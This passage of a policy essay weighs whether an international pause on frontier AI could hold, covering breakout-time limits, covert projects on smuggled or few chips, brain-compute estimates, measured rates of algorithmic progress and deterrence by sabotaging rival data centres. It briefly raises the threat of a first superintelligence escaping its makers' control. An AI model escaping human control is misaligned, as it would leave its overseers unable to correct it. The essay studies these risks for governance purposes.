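They also disagreed about whether governments would cheat. The participant thought that leaders frightened enough to destroy their own chip industries would not dare to cheat. Someone else objected that frightened governments would agree on a lower limit, and each would still gain an advantage by exceeding it. The AI Futures Project has run about a hundred tabletop exercises in which players act as governments, companies and AIs. Three or four ended with most data centres closed and the United States, China or both running a covert project on smuggled chips. These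 games show only what informed people expect governments to do, but they give some reason to doubt that fear would prevent cheating.

Davidson makes a related criticism, comparing Plan A's growing stock of chips to dry tinder. Compute in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the rule of thumb above, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. A violator could also immediately use every method that companies had published and regulators had banned.

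Plan A's solution is to make the new data centres easy to destroy. The United States would build its own in a country such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build in a country such as Canada. Chips could also be designed to stop working unless the rival government kept sending them a code. If one side broke the agreement, the other could destroy its new compute. Davidson doubts that the other side would do so, because it would lose its own data centres in return. Fear of retaliation deters a nuclear attack, but here it would deter the country that is supposed to punish the violator. Kokotajlo agrees that the losses would be huge, and wants them to be, so that nobody uses the threat in a trade dispute. In any case, the threat applies only to declared data centres, not to a covert project under a power station.

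### Longer pauses

A staff member at Lightcone, an organisation that helped produce the scenario, would rather restrict the supply of chips and let methods improve. This person thinks the restriction alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures. One of the scenario's writers called this variant one of about five plans that could compete with Plan A. Davidson leans towards a similar plan, at least at first, because governments could easily allow more chips later but would struggle to destroy valuable existing data centres.

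Covert projects are the main problem with this variant, because improved methods would leak to them. Forethought suggests improving security, favoring methods that work only at large scale, and designing software to run badly on unofficial chips. Kokotajlo, who is sympathetic to the idea, worries that nobody can uninvent a method. He also wants spare compute available for safety, since a safer design might need ten times as much. So it makes sense to add chips and slow methods if covert projects are the greater danger, but to restrict chips if the greater danger is that the agreement collapses.

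The Lightcone staff member is also open to a full stop meant to last more than 25 years. The AI Futures Project calls this Plan S and takes it seriously, but expects that even a well-run version could collapse within a decade or so. Kokotajlo said evidence that agreements can stay stable for decades would be a strong argument for Plan S.

Supporters of a long pause disagree with the project about what would happen in the meantime. The participant who wanted to dismantle the chip industry hopes that in a century the great powers might get on as well as France and Germany do now, which would make a restart much safer. Alexander thinks other dangers that AI might help reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, would grow with every decade of delay. Both views largely leave out how small a dangerous AI project could eventually become. Whether a very long pause can hold depends on that,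 even if relations between the great powers improve.

### Setting the limit by breakout time

A proposal published in September 2026 deals with the time limit differently, using a method from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least one year away from a bomb. An AI agreement would likewise set a limit strict enough that a skilled, well-funded violator would need at least two to three years to build dangerous AI. The proposal counts AI as dangerous if it can help someone carry out a biological attack or improve itself without human help.

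A limit defined this way may have to be well below the danger point. Even if AI at 80% of the dangerous level is harmless in itself, 80% is too high a limit if a violator could get from there to the dangerous level before anyone noticed. Governments could lengthen the breakout time by permitting only weaker models or fewer chips. An agreement that allowed a more capable model but half as many chips might give the same warning as one that allowed a weaker model.

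The limit could also fall after the agreement took effect. Suppose the best permitted model is 20% more capable than the one before it, and someone leaks a method that makes training 20% more efficient. The authority might order companies to destroy the better model and go back to the older one. If someone released a powerful open-weight model, governments would instead reduce how many chips anyone may hold.

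This proposal is more realistic than a fixed compute threshold because it is designed to keep working after leaks. But lowering the limit would be painful, since a stranger's actions would make companies and their customers lose systems they relied on. The proposal would require such losses at the start. Its author thought in September that AI was only one to two years from fully improving itself, so even a freeze at that month's level would not give the warning time. The author's instinct was that companies should destroy at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, which were then among the most capable models.

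In some ways AI is easier to control than uranium. Several countries can supply the parts for centrifuges, but only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. A few companies hold the weights of the best models (the numbers that training produces) and could delete them. But Iran had no bomb when it signed, whereas a great many AI chips are already in use, most of them unmonitored.

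The nuclear analogy is weakest on breakout time. Inspectors can work out how long a given stock of uranium and a given number of centrifuges would take to produce enough for a bomb, because enriched uranium doesn't help to enrich more uranium. AI does help researchers build better AI, and nobody knows exactly by how much. Suppose the remaining research would take a violator three years at the starting speed. If the speed doubles with each year's worth of that work, the violator finishes in about fifteen months. If it doubles with each half-year's worth, the violator finishes in less than nine months.

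The proposal allows for some of this by aiming for three years in the hope of getting at least one. In the example, that margin is enough for the slower feedback but not the faster, and inspectors would have trouble telling the two apart before a violator had tried. They would also need to know the dangerous level, which they can calculate for a bomb but not for AI.

Open-weight models limit how far the cap can usefully be lowered. According to the proposal, the best of them are six to eight months behind the leading closed models. Even if companies deleted every better model, a violator would still start from the open-weight ones, and each later release or leak would improve that starting point. Governments could then lengthen the breakout time only by restricting chips further.

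## The case that outsiders would defeat a pause

Restricting chips works only while dangerous AI needs a lot of them, and only if the governments that control the supply still want to restrict it. People who expect outsiders to defeat a pause doubt at least one of these conditions. Some fear a small group with a very efficient method, some a careless laboratory a year behind the leaders, and some the United States or China.

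### The small team with a cheap computer

The fear that cheap computing will put general AI within reach of small groups is older than today's AI industry. It grew out of forecasts by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who estimated how much computing the brain does and predicted when ordinary hardware would match it. Carlsmith (2020) notes in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* that both knew someone would also have to create the software, which might be very hard.

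Those forecasts were about when AI would arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky also made a claim about who would build it. He thought superintelligence would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry. In 2008 Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues began a long public debate over whether one group's AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. Hanson thought it unlikely.

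In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, describes a once-typical scenario in which a "brain in a box in a basement" needs very little compute and goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within months at most. He says most AI safety researchers now regard this as extremely unlikely or already refuted. They expect large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, to keep improving fairly smoothly as companies add compute. Byrnes still believes most of the older scenario.

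Byrnes's evidence is the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. He argues that the cortex, its outer layer, is more or less a single learning method repeated a hundred million times, and that the instructions for building the brain fit in a fairly small genome. Little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet humans invented farming, science and rockets without any change in the brain's design. So a compact and very general learning method exists, and nobody knows how it works. Byrnes thinks LLMs lack this method and make up for it with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

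He guesses that once someone finds the method, a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch, using about a thousandth of the compute that went into the LLMs of 2022. That is about 2 × 10²² FLOP if the comparison is GPT-4. In practice, he expects researchers to use roughly ten H100s for a couple of weeks. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a run of that size would need approval, but inspectors would not monitor a cluster of only ten chips.

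Byrnes thinks the method is probably 5 to 25 years away. Once it first looks promising, he expects superintelligence to take at most about two years and 30 person-years of work. Tens of thousands of companies and groups could then repeat the training.

Byrnes would like AI to arrive later, but he expects current campaigns to miss the most dangerous work, which is done by researchers who test ideas on small models and publish the results. Some of these researchers already describe their work as a safer alternative to LLMs, so a campaign against large models may help them. A cap on compute would also give many more people a reason to look for methods that need less of it. Scher and colleagues want to restrict such research, but Byrnes thinks this is so unlikely to happen that he calls discussing it a waste of time.

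### What it would cost to copy the brain

Byrnes's estimate depends partly on how fast the brain computes. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimating this. He most trusts the method that counts signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. If reproducing the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, matching the whole brain would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

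Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second, the speed of one H100, is enough to do what the brain does. He gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹, the speed of a million H100s. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, calls 10¹⁴ a very conservative upper bound and notes that a gaming card is about that fast. One commenter objected that the brain's signals are sparse and that graphics chips run such circuits very differently. Carlsmith also warns that a computer could be fast enough but still have too little memory, or move data too slowly, to match the brain.

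All these figures are for running a trained mind, which takes much less computing than training one. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. People also need years to learn, so training an AI that learned as efficiently as a person might take 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, of computing at the brain's speed. The table shows how long sixteen H100s would take to do that much computing at 40% utilisation.

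| Assumed speed of the brain (FLOP per second) | H100s with the same top speed | Training compute for 30 years of learning | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low end of Carlsmith's range) | 0.01 | 10²² FLOP | 18 days |
| 10¹⁴ (Byrnes's upper bound) | 0.1 | 10²³ FLOP | 6 months |
| 10¹⁵ (probably enough, according to Carlsmith) | 1 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years |
| 10¹⁷ (high end of Carlsmith's range) | 100 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 500 years |

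The brain's computing speed is so uncertain that a tiny covert project might be able to finish the training run in weeks, or might never be able to finish it. Nobody has yet built an AI that learns as efficiently as a person.

The table also leaves out the work of discovering the method. Byrnes agrees that this is hard, since people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand how the brain learns and have failed. But if one group finds the method and publishes it, everyone else has to pay only for the training.

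Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives the most persuasive reply in a comment on Byrnes's essay. He expects the first versions of any new method to work badly and developers to compensate with scale. He therefore thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. He adds that even a simple idea can take a long time to develop. The core of an LLM would fit in a 30-page guide, but companies needed years of research to turn it into today's models. In the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, another critic claims to have correctly predicted that general AI, like the brain, would need massive training compute.

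Greenblatt was describing a world where companies may train whatever they like on large clusters. Under a pause, members could not legally build the early, inefficient version and most outsiders could not afford it, so the pause would hold for longer than Byrnes's argument suggests. However, if researchers could make the method efficient using only small experiments, someone might build the first working system with very little hardware.

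Developments since 2025 have weakened one of Byrnes's premises, that LLMs would remain research aids comparable to a code editor. They now write most of the leading AI companies' code and do a growing share of their research. Large models may therefore become dangerous before anyone finds a new, more efficient method, which is a reason to restrict large training runs. But outsiders could also use the models they already have to look for that method.

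### If only the careful stop

A pause slows only the developers who obey it, so if those who worry most about safety stop, those who worry least will decide how fast AI advances and what precautions to take. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) similarly argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that even if leading developers correctly judge a model to be uncontrollable and decide not to deploy it, falling costs would allow more and more others to build one, until somebody did.

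The number of groups able to build a dangerous system matters more here than how reckless a typical one is. Suppose each group has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going ahead, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one does so is about 0.5% if five companies can build the system and 63% if a thousand groups can.

How soon this becomes a problem depends on how far behind the outsiders are and how much they rely on the leaders. Outsiders can read the leaders' papers, hire their former staff and train on the outputs of their models, which is called distillation. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes, who says he is no expert on the subject, argues that distillation is the main reason the compute needed to run a model of a given quality has fallen about threefold a year. If he is right, small models would improve much more slowly once the large ones stopped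 improving.

Leading companies have also become more secretive. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the design, data and methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. New methods now spread mainly through leaks, staff who change employers, and independent discovery by rivals.

An outsider that is eight months behind when the leaders stop would catch up in eight months if it could keep up its old speed without them. At only a quarter of that speed, it would need 32 months, and after that it would have nobody to copy. Plan A's rule that companies publish their research would make catching up easier for outsiders.

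The selection argument is therefore a good objection to a voluntary pause by a few companies whose rivals can still buy chips freely. It is weaker against a treaty that also restricts chips, because outsiders would then have to replace the leaders' research with very little compute. Governments outside the treaty are also not necessarily reckless, since one might refuse to join because it distrusts Washington or Beijing and still be careful with its own systems.

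### States that will not give up an advantage

Muhammad Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University, thinks the political conditions for a pause no longer exist. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (Australian Institute of International Affairs, 2026), he expects even the version he considers best, a conditional slowdown of only the most capable systems, to fail because governments now associate AI with survival and military advantage. Each would have to slow down without knowing whether its rival had done the same. He doubts that Washington would accept a freeze it could not check, or that Beijing would accept one while American companies were ahead.

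Amir's main example is the American restrictions on chip exports. Within a year after the US tightened them, the Chinese company SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone, which the restrictions were supposed to prevent. This is good evidence that China will not give up under pressure, but weaker evidence about a pause that China had agreed to, or about smaller states without a company like SMIC.

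In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticizes Plan A on the grounds that governments may not want to comply even if inspections solve the problem of trust. He accepts that the United States and China could both fear uncontrolled AI, but they would still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sees the most advanced research and who inspects military-linked sites. Plan A would attract China by giving it access to methods and time to catch up, and the United States would probably reject it for the same reasons. China would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Monitoring can reveal violations, but it doesn't give countries a reason to keep accepting the rules as technology, leaders and the balance of power change.

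Friedman reports that Plan A estimates a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the yearly risk stayed constant, it would be a little over 6%, and only about one such agreement in seven would survive intact for thirty years. A pause meant to last for decades would need a much lower yearly risk.

Another critic told the AI Futures Project that China might see no need for a deal, because it trailed the United States by perhaps eight months in AI models but led in batteries, industrial robots, electricity generation and much else. One of Plan A's authors replied that the country falling behind usually has more reason to want an agreement, so the United States would become more interested if China caught up. This is only partly reassuring, because both countries have to want the agreement at the same time.

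A better answer is that superintelligence may threaten the country that builds it. If leaders came to believe that nobody could control it, they would have reason to stop for their own survival. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar choice in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defences because such defences could have made a first strike more tempting. Inspections would then be valuable, because a government that preferred not to race could check that its rival was not racing either. But leaders would first have to be convinced of the danger, and Amir and Friedman see little sign that they will be.

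This objection also differs from the others because it concerns smaller states and private groups. Every serious plan for a pause relies on the United States and China to control the chips. If either country refuses to take part, the pause fails before these outsiders can defeat it.

### Threatening sabotage instead of signing a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter one another from building superintelligence. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and because states would break a treaty backed by neither verification nor the threat of force. The second objection applies less to the draft by Scher and colleagues, which includes both.

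Their alternative is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They would have reason to do this whether or not they expected the AI to stay under control, because they would be threatened either way. Every state would expect this sabotage, so none would try to dominate the others with AI.

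The sabotage could start with spying and then move to secret interference, such as corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often. If that failed, rivals could openly attack the data centre or its power station, first with cyberweapons and then with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that states are already in this position and need only recognise it. They propose that states make it more stable by announcing in advance what would provoke each response, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals inspect them so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

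Such threats work against a government that fears losing a large data centre. Terrorists and small pariah states are less predictable, so Hendrycks and colleagues would keep advanced chips away from them. Sellers would need licences, buyers would have to report resales, and officials would visit sites to check that the chips were still there. Software on each chip could estimate which country the chip was in and disable it if someone had moved it without permission. AI companies would also have to protect their models better against theft.

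This strategy would use many of the same tools as a pause and depends just as much on chips being scarce. It cites a correlation of more than 95% between training compute and performance on standard tests, but that figure describes current methods. If Byrnes is right that ten H100s will be enough, rivals will have no large data centre to threaten, and the chip purchase will look like thousands of others.

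Deterrence, including Plan A's similar threat against data centres, also requires governments to agree on when an AI project has become dangerous. The critic who doubted China's interest pointed out that experts would disagree about this, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. Hendrycks and colleagues see the stand-off they describe as a way to postpone superintelligence while states develop better means of inspection, and do not expect it to last for decades.

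Amir and Friedman prefer more modest measures. Amir wants human control over lethal force and crisis hotlines, because each country would benefit from these even if its rival ignored them. Friedman would add limited inspections of civilian data centres and looser export controls for countries that cooperate. These measures could make an AI race less likely to start a war, but they would not stop an outsider from building superintelligence.

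### Who discovers the danger first

Pilz and colleagues do not oppose a pause, but their analysis reveals a cost. They describe how money becomes performance in two steps. A sum of money buys a certain amount of compute, and training methods turn that compute into a model with a certain level of performance. Cheaper hardware improves the first step and better methods improve the second, with two results:

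- **The access effect:** the same performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
- **The performance effect:** the same money buys better performance each year, so the biggest spenders can keep moving ahead.

They adapted both ideas from Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, who had applied them to training data. Together the two effects mean that the leaders will usually be the first to develop a dangerous ability, and that smaller developers will get it later. In between, companies can test for the danger, software makers can repair weaknesses, and governments can tighten controls on things like laboratory equipment and orders for synthetic DNA. If everyone has the same methods and nobody changes their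 spending, the length of this warning period is:

warning period in years = log(leader's compute ÷ outsider's compute) ÷ log(yearly improvement in efficiency)

If efficiency improves threefold a year, the warning period lasts about 6.3 years when the leader has a thousand times as much compute as the outsider, and about 4.2 years when it has a hundred times as much. The period is longer if the leader keeps better methods to itself, and it ends at once if the leader releases its model for anyone to download.

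If the leaders agree to stop, outsiders gradually catch up with them. The world has already had some warning of what the leaders' existing models can do, but nobody has explored what more capable models could do. Once outsiders pass the leaders, the next dangerous ability appears first in an outsider's model, perhaps without anyone else knowing. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar effect where performance has a natural ceiling, so that leaders stop improving and others draw level, but a pause creates a ceiling only for its members.

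In the example with a thousandfold gap, the outsider would reach the frontier about six years after the pause began, if its methods kept improving at the same rate. A successful ban on research would delay its arrival. Pilz and colleagues expect a long pause to become harder to maintain as more people gain access, and they doubt that even global oversight of compute could fully control the spread.

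Under a full halt, members could use those six years to prepare, but they would know less about what to prepare for than under Plan A. Plan A's monitored projects would keep advancing and encounter new dangers first, but they would also develop the dangerous abilities sooner.

The warning is most useful for dangers that people can survive and learn from. If a leading company's model is good at finding flaws in software, the company can help fix them before criminals have a model as good. If the first superintelligence escapes its makers' control, as Scher and colleagues fear, there will be no time to prepare afterwards, so a pause would lose no useful warning of that danger. Pilz and colleagues also accept that governments may have to restrict models that nobody can control. Biological weapons are a harder case, because the leading companies might know about the danger for years and still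 have no cure when others became able to make the weapons.

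## How fast the computing needed for a given ability is falling, and whether a pause would slow the fall

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, and most estimates of how long a pause could hold depend on a similar rate. That rate comes from years when the leading companies were also buying far more chips. A pause would stop this buildup, and recent experiments suggest that the compute needed would then fall more slowly.

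### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers compare training methods by their compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs 8 × 10²² FLOP to reach a certain test score and the new one needs 2 × 10²², the gain is four. A developer who switches can reach the same score with a quarter of the compute, or use the same amount and get the result the old method would have reached with four times as much.

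The gain can depend on the size of the run. If C is the compute that the old method uses and f(C) is the gain at that size, then:

compute the new method needs = C ÷ f(C)

If an improvement's gain, f, is 4 at every size of training run, a university laboratory benefits as much as a large company. The gain from a scale-dependent improvement rises with the amount of computing, C, so the same method might have a gain of 2 in a tiny run and 1,000 in an enormous one.

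Companies keep many of their methods secret, so researchers usually estimate the yearly rate from finished models. One approach is to pick a test score, find the models that reached it, and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it fell. Few models match any given score, so one unusual pair can badly distort the estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply a fivefold improvement every month, or about 240 million-fold a year.

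The other approach is to fit a statistical model to many published systems. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 for language models from 2012 to 2023, assuming that methods improve at a steady rate and that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. They found that the compute needed for a given ability halves about every eight months, which is close to the threefold yearly fall in the MIRI draft.

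### Estimates from 1.1× to 300× a year

One of that study's authors reviewed the evidence in 2026 in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The review covers the 2024 study and three from 2025: a second by Ho and colleagues, one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and one by Aaron Scher, the first author of MIRI's draft.

| Study | Method | Central estimate of the yearly fall | Range |
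|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | statistical model, trend lines | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95% interval) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | statistical model | 3× | 2× to 40× (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | statistical model, trend lines | 6× in the main approach, 10× and 20× in two others | 2× to 50× in the main approach |
| Scher (2025) | trend lines | median 16×, overall guess 20× | 2× to 200× (80% interval) |

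The estimates in the review range from about 1.1× to 300× a year, including their error bars. The reviewer's best guess is 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, but the reviewer admits that this might change from day to day. The guess is higher than the 2024 figure partly because it covers all of training, while the 2024 study looked only at pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The later stages, called post-training, teach the model to reason and follow instructions, and companies publish too little about them for anyone to work out a trend.

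Parker Whitfill has argued that the 2024 study may be badly wrong in the other direction. Some companies have better methods and data than others. If those companies also use more compute, a model that assumes everyone's methods are equal will give a wrong estimate of how much methods improve over time. Whitfill estimates that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the published one. At that rate, a threefold yearly fall would shrink to about 1.13×.

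These disagreements matter for a limit of sixteen chips. At Scher's median of 16× a year, a job that takes sixteen H100s would need only one after a year. At 1.13× a year, that would take more than 22 years.

A comparison in the review supports a rate in between. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, though both took about the same amount of training compute. That works out to an improvement of 2× to 5× a year, but the comparison covers only one pair of models on one test.

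### The gains that appear only at large scale

All these estimates are based on finished models, so they can't easily separate gains from a better method from gains that come when a bigger training run gets more out of an old method. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) separated the two by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to find out which inventions had produced the 2024 study's total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

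The first experiments were ablations, which put back the old version of one component of a modern system at a time. The test system was a small Transformer, and the components included its optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model during training) and the way it keeps track of word order. Most of the changes made training less than twice as efficient. Together with the Transformer design itself, they made training 7.9 times as efficient as it was with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the older design that reads text one word at a time. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×, so the improvements partly overlapped. Including estimates from other papers for better data and other changes brought the total to about 76×, far short of 22,000×.

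The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and measured their loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. They assumed that no model could get below a loss of 1.9 on this text. The remainder fell with training compute C as follows:

Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 ÷ C⁰·⁰⁹³

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 ÷ C⁰·⁰⁶⁷

The Transformer's exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. To reach the same loss, the LSTM needs more compute by a factor that grows in proportion to C⁰·²⁸, where C is the LSTM's compute. This factor nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the same curves to the largest runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. Scher and colleagues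 credit the Transformer with a sevenfold gain, which matches these results only for very small runs.

Most other changes helped by about the same factor at every size, but one gain grew with scale. It came from correcting how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. A rule from 2020, known as Kaplan scaling after its lead author, put too much into the model. In 2022 the "Chinchilla" study showed that model size and data should grow together. The correction hardly matters in small runs, but it gives a gain of about 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the scale that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023. At that scale the Transformer contributes 352× and the remaining changes 2.6×, and multiplying all three gains gives a total of about 3,360×.

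These totals have changed between versions of the paper. The comparison that matters most for a pause is between the gain as compute actually grew and the gain if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, takes this comparison from an earlier version of the paper. Gundlach and colleagues give a third total in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

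| Version | Period | Gain as compute grew | Gain at small scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, as Forethought reports it | 2017–2025 | 21,400× | 155× at 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| Abstract for ICML 2026 | 2012–2023 | 6,930× | under 100× |
| Revised version | 2012–2023 | 3,360× | about 20× at 10¹⁶ FLOP |

The gap between large and small runs appears in every version, but its size is very uncertain. The experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia chips and went no higher than about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the 2025 figure extends their curves by roughly five orders of magnitude. In the revised version, changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485× to 35,860×, even with the curves fixed to the measured results. Developers have also spent years tuning Transformers and very little time tuning large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might scale better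 than the one tested.

The period over which the 155× accumulated is also doubtful. Forethought spreads it over eight years, which gives 1.9× a year and halves the computing needed every thirteen months. But Epoch AI's review converts a total of just over 20,000× from the same paper into 2.23× a year, which implies a period of about twelve years. Over twelve years, 155× is only 1.5× a year. Almost all of the 155× also came from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, which can't happen again. Gundlach and colleagues found that the same series of modern models improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers, so the older baseline can be misleading.

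An outsider with sixteen H100 chips would benefit from nearly everything developers have already discovered. One H100 at full speed performs 10¹⁸ FLOP in about 17 minutes. Sixteen at 40% utilisation would perform about 2 × 10²³ in a year, well above the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues find the 3,360-fold gain. The Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with scale, so if the outsider can't add chips, that advantage stops growing and further progress has to come from new ideas or better data.

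### Progress with the same amount of compute

The most useful evidence for predicting what would happen under a compute cap is how much the computing needed for a given ability fell for people who already used Transformers and did not increase their compute. Several measurements approximate this.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes and public data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44 times. They tested the models on fairly easy questions, mostly multiple choice, and the results were noisy.

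*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by Byrnes, covers a longer span. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. A small open project called nanochat now matches it for $73, about a 600th of the cost. Byrnes attributes roughly a factor of six to cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of a hundred for software and data. He guesses that data contributed the most, about a factor of eight. GPT-2 was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and nanochat on a carefully selected collection of educational texts.

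| Evidence | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues: changes that help equally at every size, without data | 2017–2023 | 2.6× | 1.2× |
| Byrnes: changes to the learning method since the Transformer | 2018–2026 | probably under 10× | about 1.3× |
| Patel and Han: recipes and data at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2019–2025 | 44× | 1.9× |
| nanochat against GPT-2, leaving out cheaper hardware | 2019–2026 | 100× | 1.9× |

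So the learning method itself has improved slowly, and better data brings the total efficiency gain to nearly twofold a year. At that rate, the computing needed for a given ability would fall a hundredfold in about seven years, compared with four years at threefold a year and two years at tenfold.

The best evidence that small runs can improve much faster comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard on fixed hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold speed-up in 82 steps over roughly two years. Some of this comes from using the chips more fully, which has a limit, and the starting point left plenty of room for improvement. But an outsider cares about how long its chips take, whatever the source of the savings.

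METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that each 1% speed-up in the contest took about 16 hours of skilled work, or $2,500, though it stresses that the figure is very uncertain. At that rate, making a small training run twice as fast would take about 1,100 hours, or $175,000. One good engineer could do it in a little over half a year. The cost would rise as the easy improvements ran out, but the contest suggests that a covert project could do useful research with few chips.

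### The acceleration of 2026

Most of the measurements above stop in 2025 or earlier. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Each figure is a model's loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code after pretraining. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty about the next piece of code as a number of equally likely options. That number was about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 and 2.1 for the model at 0.76.

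Later that month, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to Pachocki's data on 13 models. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. A drop of 0.1 now takes about eight months instead of more than four years.

Part of the contrast comes from slow progress in the earlier period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong forum member gw (2026) attributes the jump largely to a backlog, since OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and its model of around March 2026 combined two years of research. Pachocki likewise attributes most of the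 acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

None of this shows how much compute a small project needs. OpenAI published dates and losses without the compute behind each model, so a lower loss could come from more chips, better methods or both. The combined effect is also hard to calculate, because nobody knows the lowest loss any model could reach on this code. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's loss follows the Transformer curve that Gundlach and colleagues measured on ordinary text. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would then take about 7 times as much compute, or an equivalent improvement in methods, if the lowest possible loss is zero, and about 130 times as much if it is 0.5.

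The loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with its own loss curve and a list of drawbacks. The largest gap is reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on an index of abilities and o3 scores 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either but scores only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3.

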